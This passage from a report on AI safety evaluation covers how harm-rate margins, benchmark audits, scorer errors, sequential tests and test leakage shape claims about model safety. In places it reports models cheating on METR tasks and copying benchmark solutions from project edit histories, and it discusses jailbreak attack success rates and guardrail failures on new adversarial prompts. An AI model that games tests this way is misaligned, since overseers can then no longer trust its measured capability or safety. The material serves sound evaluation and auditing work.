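With a hypothetical limit of 40 hours, or one working week, the model would be almost 29 hours under the limit by the standard rule and at least 230 hours over it if cheating counted as success. METR had its rule before it tested this model, so the 11.3-hour estimate did not come from a change in scoring. But that rule gives the widest margin of the three, and it may underestimate a model that cheated on tasks it could also have solved honestly. If METR had published only one estimate, readers could not have seen how much it depended on the rule.

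METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions, but also that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

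METR routinely checks for errors that could make a model's score too high or too low. It flags runs that may involve cheating, and reviewers can mark these as failures, which can only lower the score. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), because a model that ran out might have succeeded with more.

### Faulty items found after release

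Developers usually want high scores on capability tests, so they have a reason to investigate the items their models fail. Correcting those items raises the score and narrows the safety margin, whereas rechecking only the harmful outputs on a harm test widens it.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, came from an earlier clean-up in 2024, when experts reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark and kept those that seemed fair. OpenAI connected this work to its safety framework because a flawed test could lead it to underestimate or overestimate a model in an important risk category.

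OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way, such as with a function name that the problem never mentioned. Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description.

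Those percentages imply that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. The true number could be higher, because the audit did not cover the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. Leaving those out also made the engineers more likely to find tests that reject correct answers than tests that accept wrong ones, because models tend to pass the second kind.

The faults made coding ability look too low. A model that solved 400 of the 500 problems but none of the 82 faulty ones would score 80% on the full set and 96% with the faulty ones removed. If coding ability were the dangerous skill, the faults would have made that model's safety margin look 16 points too large. But OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems during training, which pushes scores up. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench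 Pro.

Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and flagged 286. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks more closely, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Software engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

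This audit found that some tests were too strict and others were so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass. The engineers named incomplete tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review did so in 4.1%. Neither figure comes from a random sample, because the filter used model attempts and the engineers saw only flagged tasks.

Checks of successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro lowered scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after the coding company Cursor blocked those histories and restricted internet access, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest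 that an audit of failures alone would have missed a large error.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, went through a similar process with FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. It originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty and planned to collect further errors as it found them. Particular models' answers revealed some of them. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an evaluation of GPT-5.2 Pro exposed faults in two problems, and that Epoch raised the scores of five model versions that deserved credit for one or both.

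A broader search found many more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* recorded changes to 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. The 7% and 42% may not count exactly the same kinds of fault, but the gap suggests that waiting for errors to turn up had missed most of them. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's announcements, the ranking of models stayed broadly similar but scores rose. A margin based on the old scores would therefore have been too wide.

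### Changing the limit

Developers can also change the limit, or what they promise to do when a model reaches it. In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the earlier policy set out capability levels and the safeguards required at each one. That policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (quoted in PC Gamer). The new version dropped that commitment.

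Anthropic said it had learned the policy's benefits and shortcomings from two years of experience, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It also argued that if one company pauses while its rivals continue, the world may be no safer. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious but nonbinding goals.

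In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, and asks whether it broke its promises. Competition was the most likely reason for a company to want to break such a promise, so a commitment that a company can drop under competitive pressure offers little protection when people most need it. However, a promise to pause may do little good if competitors ignore it.

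The policy change mainly affects what the safety margin means. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a capability limit without the required safeguards was supposed to trigger a pause. Under the new one, the same score could have a different consequence, even if the limit didn't change. A reader who compares margins from before and after February 2026 therefore also has to compare the policies. xAI made a more direct change by dropping its numerical limits in June 2026, so nobody can calculate whether its margin grew or shrank.

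### How auditors can check a revision

A dated version log lets an auditor check whether a change came before or after a result. The log should give the old and new wording or figures, the reason for the change and the event that prompted it. Epoch's log records how many problems it corrected and removed in each part of FrontierMath, and links to the old version. METR's log has a dated entry for the March correction. By contrast, xAI's changelog for Grok 4.6 left out the old scores. Even a complete log lists only the changes that somebody made, so an auditor can't use it to find favorable results that nobody checked.

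Scoring the same models on both versions of a benchmark shows how much of an apparent change came from the test. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on METR's old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. Comparing GPT-5's old result with Opus 4.5's new one would give 2.3, which neither set of tasks supports. METR recalculated time horizons for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some older models were no longer available. A developer that may need to revise a benchmark should therefore keep access to its old models, or at least their saved outputs.

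To detect one-sided corrections, an auditor can have people recheck outputs without knowing the original labels. In the running example, the reviewers would get the 6 flagged outputs mixed in random order with a random sample of the other 514. The sample has to be large. If 5 of the 514 are harmful, a sample of 50 has only a 40% chance of including any of them, while a sample of 250 has a 96% chance. Multiplying the number of harmful outputs in the larger sample by 514/250 gives an unbiased estimate of how many the scorer missed, as long as the reviewers judge the sampled outputs correctly.

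Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, used a blind check of this kind in an audit of six benchmarks that test whether AI models recognise danger in a picture. Two people judged whether 100 answers contained a warning. They saw each request with its answer, in shuffled order, but not the picture, the model's name or the AI judges' earlier verdicts. Half of the answers came from safe scenes and half from dangerous ones, so the check could find errors in both. OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro reviewers also had to form their own judgement before using the automated analysis, but they knew that every task they reviewed was already under suspicion.

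When several analyses are reasonable, a developer can report all of them, as METR did for Opus 4.6. For a safety claim, the analysis that gives the highest plausible capability or harm rate matters most. If the model stays under the limit even in that analysis, the choice of analysis can't have produced the pass. If the model passes under some analyses and fails under others, the developer should report that the result depends on the choice. Someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable, and a developer could leave out unfavorable ones.

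Pre-registration deals with such changes by fixing the rules before the results exist. Barrios and Barrios wrote a specification for every analysis, covering the question, data, measures and decision rule, and froze it together with the scripts. If they had to change a specification, they recorded the change before calculating any result it affected. Their analysis scripts also would not run if an output file already existed, so nobody could quietly overwrite a result.

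They then published 30 predictions that had failed. For example, they had expected at least 95% of a model's scores to agree closely when calculated on two different graphics processors, but only 37% to 41% did. They had also expected every pair of AI judges to agree on at least 85% of answers, but one pair agreed on only 77%. They disclosed that they had changed two frozen files by adding entries, and had discarded two sets of human labels, one of which exactly duplicated another set. Readers can see from such a record that the researchers did not keep only the results that suited them.

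This is still the researchers' own account. An outsider can check it more easily if an independent registry holds a dated copy of the plan, because otherwise a developer could write the rules after seeing the result and claim they were set in advance. A registered rule can still be too lenient. In the running example, a useful plan would state what counts as harmful, when a prompt is faulty enough to remove, and how many outputs reviewers will recheck, regardless of whether the model passes.

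Developers shouldn't keep a known error just because it was in the registered plan. If the developer discovers after the test that 10 of the 520 prompts contain garbled text, it can remove all 10, including those that drew safe answers, and publish the count with and without them. Suppose one of the 10 produced one of the 2 harmful outputs. The count becomes 1 in 510, and the exact upper bound falls from 1.21% to 0.93%. The model now passes the 1% limit, but only because of a decision made after the result, so anyone relying on that pass should want to see it repeated on new prompts.

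## Testing again with new runs, new items and new scorers

A model that passed because of luck, selection or a late change to the test may fail when the test is repeated with new material. Independent resampling means repeating a measurement with runs, items or scorers that were not used in the original result. An auditor can replace any of these, or have the model retrained.

| What the auditor replaces | What stays the same | What this can expose |
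|---|---|---|
| Runs | Prompts, scorer and model | Luck in how the model happened to answer |
| Items | Scorer and model | An easy set of prompts, prompts removed after a failure, and leakage |
| Scorer | The model's outputs | Harmful outputs that the first scorer missed or excused |
| Training run | Training data and method | A low harm rate that belongs to one trained copy |

### What each kind of repetition shows

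New runs take the least work. Suppose 60 of the 520 prompts each have a 10% chance of producing a harmful output and the rest have no chance. The true rate across all 520 is 1.15%, but a single pass gives 2 harmful outputs or fewer about 5% of the time. Ten more passes would give around 60 in 5,200 and show that such a pass had understated the rate. Angell and colleagues used repeat runs to uncover rare harmful answers.

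In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeat runs help, using eight Norwegian safety scenarios scored from 0 to 100. For models with their safety training intact, one run typically differed from the average of ten by 8.3 points, and the average of nine runs differed by 0.9. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the nine runs were among the ten used for the average.

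A model that has learned to refuse the original 520 prompts will keep refusing them however often an auditor repeats them. To detect this, the auditor needs new prompts produced by the same procedure as the originals. If the auditor uses a harsher procedure, a higher harm rate may only mean that the prompts were harder. METR's January update, which included new tasks, raised GPT-5's time horizon by more than half, which shows how much new items can change a published score. But METR chose the new tasks itself, so this wasn't an independent replication.

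An auditor can replace the scorer without access to the model, as long as the developer saved the outputs. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rescored 8,862 attempts by frontier models at tasks from five programming benchmarks. The benchmarks' own tests had passed 4,487 of them. For each passing solution, an AI agent looked for requirements in the task description that the solution might have violated and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the description required the behaviour it checked. Of the solutions that had passed, 1,545 failed the new tests, which lowered the success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

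On a test of dangerous programming skills, that change would widen the safety margin by 17 points. But Yao and colleagues rechecked only the passes, so any correct solutions that the original tests wrongly rejected still count as failures.

The bootstrap also resamples, but only from the original 520 results. If 2 of those are harmful, the 95th percentile of the number of harmful outputs per resample is 5, which gives an upper bound of 0.96%, just inside the limit. The exact bound is 1.21%. If the original test had found no harmful outputs, every resample would also contain none, and the bootstrap bound would be zero.

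A larger sample would fix that weakness, but the bootstrap would still depend on the original labels, so it can't reveal leakage or a faulty scorer. If the model has memorised the prompts, or the scorer has missed 5 harmful outputs, the draws repeat the same errors.

### When two rates are comparable

An auditor's rate can contradict a developer's only if both measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for comparing attack success rates, which measure how often testers succeed in getting undesirable behaviour from a model. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and each reported rate must validly measure its quantity.

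The first condition can fail because of how testers count successes. One published comparison gave a new jailbreak method a success rate of 0.89 and an older method 0.31. The new method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while the older method drew one response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

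Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated another study's baseline, using its 160 prompts and the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat. That study had reported a success rate of 0.31 from one response to each unmodified prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each prompt, counted a success if any was harmful, and got a rate of 0.83. They used a different scorer and a high temperature, so the counting rule may not explain the whole rise.

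In the running case, suppose every prompt has the same 0.38% chance per run of producing a harmful output. An auditor who ran each prompt ten times and counted it as failed if any run was harmful would report a failure rate of about 3.8%, ten times the developer's rate for the same model and prompts. That rate can't be compared with a limit meant for single runs.

The second condition can fail if the scorer treats two models differently. In an example from the same paper, two models both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the scorer correctly classifies 80% of the outputs from each, but it reports success rates of 0.46 for the first and 0.60 for the second. Those figures imply that it flags 76% of the harmful outputs and 16% of the harmless ones from the first model, compared with 90% and 30% from the second. Checking the scorer's overall accuracy on each model would not reveal this difference.

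The prompts can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from the set of 160. They judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. If a scorer correctly passes the answers to harmless prompts, those answers lower the measured harm rate and make the margin look wider.

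### An audit of the running case

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 fresh prompts by the developer's procedure, runs each once and finds 36 harmful outputs, or 1.2%. The estimated margin falls from +0.62 percentage points to −0.20. But a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would give 36 or more harmful outputs about 16% of the time. The lowest true rate still compatible with the count (the exact one-sided 95% lower bound) is 0.89%, so the auditor hasn't proven a breach of the 1% limit.

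The auditor also has not proven that anything was wrong with the original test. The two tests found 38 harmful outputs in total. If the harm rate was the same in both, the probability that 2 or fewer of the 38 would come from the developer's 520 prompts is about 0.07 (one-sided Fisher's exact test), so chance remains a plausible explanation for the difference.

The audit shows that the developer overstated the margin. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 0.89%, so the true margin is at most 0.11 points and the reported margin of 0.62 points was at least 0.51 points too high. This holds whether the cause was luck, selection or leakage.

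The auditor therefore needs more than two possible verdicts. For an audit of 3,000 prompts against a 1% limit, the exact bounds give these:

| Harmful outputs in 3,000 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | Margin confirmed | The upper bound is below 1% |
| 21 to 39 | Margin not confirmed | The bounds lie on either side of 1% |
| 40 or more | Limit exceeded | The lower bound is above 1% |

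With 36 harmful outputs, the developer could truthfully announce that an independent audit found no proof of a breach, and the auditor could truthfully say that the model hadn't been shown to be safe. The developer and auditor should agree before the audit on who has to prove what, because that determines which statement should decide the release. If the developer has to show that the model meets the limit, "margin not confirmed" means it can't release the model on this evidence.

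Pooling the two samples gives 38 in 3,520, or 1.08%. Pooling would be reasonable if the developer had chosen the model before the original test. If the original result was the best of ten, pooling brings the winner's curse back into the estimate, so the auditor should use only the fresh prompts.

### How large an audit must be

The closer the true rate is to the limit, the more prompts the auditor needs. For an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number is approximately

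*n* = (1.645 × √(*L*(1 − *L*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − *L*)²

where *p* is the true rate and *L* is the limit.

| True harm rate | Right verdict under a 1% limit | Prompts for an 80% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Margin confirmed | about 1,200 |
| 0.5% | Margin confirmed | about 2,000 |
| 0.8% | Margin confirmed | about 14,200 |
| 1.2% | Limit exceeded | about 16,300 |
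| 1.5% | Limit exceeded | about 2,800 |
| 2% | Limit exceeded | about 800 |

An audit of 3,000 prompts was large enough to test the developer's claim, because it would have confirmed the margin about 99% of the time if the true rate had been 0.38%. But if the true rate had been 1.2%, the audit would have had only about a 27% chance of proving a breach. These figures assume that the prompts are unrelated. If they come in families with a design effect of 1.9, an audit would need about 31,000 prompts to prove a breach at a rate of 1.2%.

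A larger audit would do little to show that the original test was faulty, because the original sample is so small. Even if the true rate were exactly 1.2%, the original test would give a count of 2 or fewer about 5% of the time by chance. To find out why the original count was low, the auditor would have to look at how the developer chose the model and scored the outputs.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

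The exact bounds are valid only if the auditor fixes the number of prompts in advance. People often check results as they come in and stop when they like them. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

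Suppose a developer plans to stop testing and pass a model if it has produced no harmful outputs after 299 prompts, at most one after 473, or at most two after 628. Each check is valid on its own, because a model with a true harmful-output rate of exactly 1% would pass it no more than the permitted 5% of the time. But that model has a 9.3% chance of passing at least one of the three. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who continuously checks an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

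Sequential tests avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis under test, at odds that would be fair if it were true. A gambler can't expect to profit from fair bets, so a large profit is evidence against the hypothesis. After *t* prompts with *h* harmful outputs, the auditor's money is

*E* = (*p*₁/*L*)^*h* × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *L*))^(*t* − *h*)

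where *L* is the limit and *p*₁ is the rate the auditor bets on. This is a likelihood ratio, which Ramdas and colleagues explain is the best bet when *p*₁ is the true rate. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that *E* ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as *E* reaches 20.

To confirm a margin, the auditor bets against the hypothesis that the rate is 1% or more. With *p*₁ set at 0.4%, each harmless output multiplies the money by about 1.006 and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.4. If no harmful outputs appear, the auditor can stop after 496 prompts. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need only 299, because it doesn't have to allow for stopping at any time. Each harmful output adds about 150 prompts. For the developer's 2 harmful outputs in 520 prompts, *E* would be 3.7, well short of the required 20.

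If the true rate is 0.4%, the sequential audit takes about 1,270 prompts on average. A fixed test needs about 1,300 prompts to have an 80% chance of confirming the margin, and otherwise it is inconclusive.

To prove a breach, the auditor sets *p*₁ above the limit instead. With *p*₁ at 1.5%, the audit's 36 harmful outputs in 3,000 give an *E* of 0.66, slightly below its starting value of 1. Even 1.2%, the best choice in hindsight, gives only 1.8. An auditor who had used this method from the start could keep adding prompts until *E* was large enough in one of the two tests, whereas extending a fixed test of 3,000 prompts in this way would raise the error rate.

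Zhou and colleagues extend the method to auditors who choose each prompt after seeing earlier answers, as skilled attackers do. Such an auditor looks for difficult cases, so the results don't estimate the average harm rate, but they can be used to test whether the model performs below a required standard on some sufficiently common kind of input. A second test is of the hypothesis that the auditor's own strategy would eventually find such a weakness, and the model passes the audit if that hypothesis is rejected.

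In the experiments, this sometimes gave a rigorous conclusion after only 20 observations. But a pass shows that the model is robust in general only if the auditor's strategy would find any weakness that exists. If the auditor is weak, a pass mostly reflects that rather than the model's robustness.

### How scorer errors change the harm rate

Fresh prompts can't correct a faulty scorer. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it marks as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it marks as harmless. If the true harm rate is *p*, the observed rate will on average be

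*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the harmful outputs that the scorer catches, and the second counts the false alarms. Suppose the true rate is 1.2%, the sensitivity is 60% and the specificity is 99.9%. The observed rate will be about 0.82%, so a model over the limit will appear to be under it. With a specificity of 98%, a model that produced no harmful outputs would have an observed rate of 2%.

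A scorer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its rate of either false positives or false negatives. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about judges that accept most answers as correct. The equivalent in a harm test is a scorer that marks every output as harmless. If 1.2% of outputs were harmful, it would be right 98.8% of the time and would detect none of the harm.

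Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*p* = (*q* − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies it to the audit's observed rate of 1.2%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.20% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 1.38% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.88% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 0% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.84% |

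A change in specificity from 99.9% to 99.5% moves the model across the limit, and specificity is hard to measure that precisely. If people check 500 harmless outputs and the scorer has flagged none of them, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which is half the observed rate.

#### Correcting with human labels

A more direct method is to run the blind recheck on the audit's own flagged and unflagged outputs. Suppose people check all 36 flagged outputs and a random 600 of the 2,964 that the scorer passed. They find that 30 of the 36 and 2 of the 600 are harmful, which suggests that the scorer missed about 10 in all. The corrected count is 40 in 3,000, or 1.33%.

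Those 2 missed outputs are a very small sample. At 95% confidence, the scorer could have missed as many as 28, which would put the harm rate on these 3,000 prompts at 1.9%. Having the scorer mark another 100,000 outputs wouldn't narrow that range much. Narrowing it takes more human labels, and when harm is rare, people may have to check nearly every output.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combine the Rogan–Gladen correction with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-labelled ones, the ordinary interval almost never contained the true score, while theirs did about 95% of the time. On votes from Chatbot Arena, their intervals contained the right figure at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 points wide.

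They also compare this approach with having people score a random sample without the AI judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than human scoring alone. The judge helps most when about half the answers are correct. By their formula, if the true rate is 1%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to be slightly above 99% to help.

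Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the question a developer most often has, which is whether the harm rate is below a limit. They convert the limit *L* to the scale of the imperfect scorer:

*L*′ = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *L*

They then lower the converted limit to allow for sampling error in the scorer's flag rate and in its estimated sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the scorer has 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs labelled by people. The 1% limit on harmful outputs converts to a 1.30% limit on flagged outputs, but after the allowance, a model passes only if the scorer flags at most 0.79% of 3,000 outputs. With unlimited outputs, the threshold would rise only to 0.93%, which corresponds to a corrected harm rate of 0.54%. The remaining gap between 0.93% and 1.30% comes from having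 so few human labels.

Feng and colleagues aim to keep the chance of false certification below a chosen level, and they find that uncertainty about the scorer's error rates greatly reduces the test's power. Their main illustration uses a limit of 25%. The threshold relies on a normal approximation, so it's only a rough guide when the limit is 1% and there are only a handful of false alarms.

#### When the correction fails

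All these corrections assume that the scorer makes errors at the same rates in the human-labelled sample and in the test. Lee and colleagues show that their method stays unbiased even if the two sets contain different shares of correct answers. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative that adds the average difference between human and AI labels to the AI's score, can be biased in that case. Both methods can be biased if the outputs in one set are harder to judge.

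In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), corrected accuracy scores exceeded 100% in 30 of 35 cases, and in 28 of these the whole confidence interval was above 100%. The correction applied the judges' error rates on the full set of answers to easier subsets, on which the judges made fewer mistakes. More labels from the full set would have made the scores more precise without fixing this error.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a much smaller sample of 48 labelled examples for each version compared. Those were too few for a precise corrected score, and using a larger sample would still have meant assuming that it resembled the target. Drawing the human-labelled outputs at random from the audit, as in the example with 36 and 600, avoids that assumption.

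### How much scorers disagree

Errors this large occur in safety tests. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had marked as harmful during attacks on four open models. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other automated judges averaged little better than chance.

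This was an unusually hard test, because one automated judge had already flagged every output as harmful. Flagging harmless outputs by mistake also understates the margin. Nobody labelled the outputs that the first judge had passed as safe, so we can't tell from the study how many harmful ones that judge missed.

Gautam and colleagues checked for missed failures, using a frontier model as the reference. Their smallest local judge gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44% of the cases the reference rated critical or high in severity. Two larger judges did this about 10% of the time, and the reference's verdicts differed from its own earlier ones in 4% of cases. If a scorer missed 44% of harmful outputs and raised no false alarms, a true rate of 1.2% would be measured as 0.67%.

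They also varied the prober, the AI model that wrote the probing messages, and this affected the scores about as much as the choice of judge. They treat any change to the scenarios, prober, judge or settings as a new instrument whose scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. An auditor who replaces the scorer should therefore run it on the developer's saved outputs as well as the new ones. Otherwise, a difference between the developer's rate and the auditor's could come from either the prompts or the scorer.

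Adding more automated scorers doesn't settle which one is right. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had seven safety judges label about 563,000 responses. The judges' agreement was 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to about 0.81 when the researchers kept only responses that either none or at least five of the seven judges had marked as harmful. That filter removed 45% of the data, including the responses most likely to reveal a scorer's mistakes. Removing them may be useful for training a classifier, which was the purpose here, but in an audit it would change the set of responses used to calculate the harm rate.

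### Training the model again

A harm rate may also depend on random events during training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with three separately trained models for each of 25 mixtures of training data. They made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models of one billion parameters. They collected 20 responses from each model to 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt got past the models' refusals.

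Two models that shared an original training run, and differed only in the order of the safety examples, failed on almost the same prompts. Their failure rates correlated at 0.984 after correcting for noise in the 20 responses. For models trained separately on the same data, the correlation was 0.811, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different data. Reusing the same random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, raised the same-data correlation only to 0.844, so even that didn't reproduce the original weaknesses.

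Models from separate training runs also differed in how often they failed. A single model's average failure rate typically differed from the long-run average for its data mixture by 3.44 percentage points. Averaging over three separately trained copies reduced that difference to 1.99 points. Because the mixtures differed by only about 3.5 points, comparing one model from each of two mixtures ranked the mixtures in the wrong order 23% of the time.

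These figures come from small models that failed often, so they can't be applied directly to a 1% limit. They also depend on the scorer, an automated judge that missed many refusals. The average failure rate was 52.8% using the judge's labels, but fell to 27.8% after a check against human labels. The judge's errors don't fully explain the pattern of failures, though. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses without seeing the judge's labels, models from the same training run still resembled each other more than models from separate runs.

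If a developer releases the exact copy it tested, this variation doesn't make the margin wrong, because the margin describes only that copy. The variation matters when the developer uses one copy's result as evidence about a training method, or applies the margin to a retrained model. Training a frontier model several times just for an audit would be very expensive, so a claim about the method will usually rest on a single copy.

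Testing a retrained model only with attacks that worked on an earlier copy can make the new model look safer than it is. Chang and colleagues compared the success of 91 attack templates across copies of a model. The most successful template on one copy was also the most successful on the other in only 27% of comparisons between separately trained copies, compared with 67% when only the safety training was repeated. When they selected the 10% of prompts that one model failed on most often, a separately trained copy failed on them about 7% less often. Auditors should therefore search for new attacks on a retrained model as well as repeating the old ones.

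## Testing on items the developer has not seen

An audit with fresh prompts can still miss a problem if the developer has trained the model on those prompts or close copies. A held-out test avoids this by using items that the developer never saw and that had no influence on the model. Sample splitting also holds items back, but only from the choice between finished variants, so the model may have been trained on them.

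### How leakage lowers the measured harm rate

Leakage can happen by accident, because companies collect training text from the web, where public benchmarks are posted. It can also happen when a safety team trains a model to refuse prompts from a public list. A developer can also tune a model to a test without training on any of its prompts, by adjusting a filter until the score is low enough.

Let *θ* be the model's true harm rate on prompts of this kind, and let *λ* be the share of harmful outputs that leakage and tuning have removed from the public test alone. On average,

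public rate = (1 − *λ*) × *θ*

If *θ* is 1.2% and *λ* is two thirds, the public rate is 0.4%, and 2 harmful outputs in 520 is a typical result. The developer then reports a margin of about +0.6 percentage points under the 1% limit, but the true margin is −0.2 points. Held-out prompts should give a rate of about 1.2%, so the held-out rate minus the public rate estimates *λθ*, the overstatement of 0.8 points. If training on the public prompts also makes the model safer on new ones, that real improvement lowers *θ* and doesn't count as overstatement.

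The gap can have other causes, though:

held-out rate − public rate = leakage and tuning + difference in content + difference in scoring + chance

A model's harm rate can differ between public and held-out sets because the prompts differ in topic or difficulty. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 0.2% on easy prompts and 3% on hard ones. Its overall rate would be 0.48% on a public set with 10% hard prompts and 1.6% on a held-out set with 50% hard prompts. The gap of 1.12 percentage points would look like leakage even if the model had never seen either set. A stricter scorer on the held-out set could produce a similar gap.

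The simplest way to match two sets is to write one large pool of prompts and split it at random, which balances even the features nobody thought to measure. If the public set already exists, the auditor has to write new prompts that imitate it. The auditor can then check the match by testing a model that can't have trained on either set, since any gap between its scores on the two sets must come from something other than leakage.

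When harmful outputs are rare, it is hard to rule out chance as the cause of a gap between public and held-out results. If the model gave 2 harmful outputs on 520 public prompts and 8 on 520 held-out ones, a one-sided Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.054, so even a fourfold difference would just miss the usual 5% threshold. But the auditor doesn't need a significant gap to judge the margin, because they can compare the held-out result directly with the limit.

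### A large gap on unmatched prompts

A guardrail model is a classifier that reads a request and decides whether to block it before it reaches the main model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that training on benchmark data may have inflated the public scores, and that guardrails should be judged mainly by how well they generalize.

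The public and new sets contain different shares of harmless prompts, which a guardrail gets right by letting them through. The rows in the paper's table of sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445, because they include 610 harmless prompts and the total row lists 510. The models' overall accuracy figures match only the 510 count, so the analysis probably left out 100 of the harmless prompts in the table. That would make 500 of the 1,300 public prompts harmless (38%), but only 10 of the 145 new ones (7%).

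This difference alone can create a gap in scores. LlamaGuard-3-8B lets most prompts through, so it classified 97.3% of harmless prompts correctly but only 21.8% of harmful ones. Its overall score would fall on any set with a smaller share of harmless prompts.

Young reports each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts combined, without separate figures for public and new ones. Subtraction gives a range for each missing figure, depending on how many of the 10 new harmless prompts the model got right.

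| Guardrail model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Reported drop | Drop on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 points | 53 to 62 points |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 points | 31 to 40 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 points | −6 to 3 points |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 points | −4 to 5 points |

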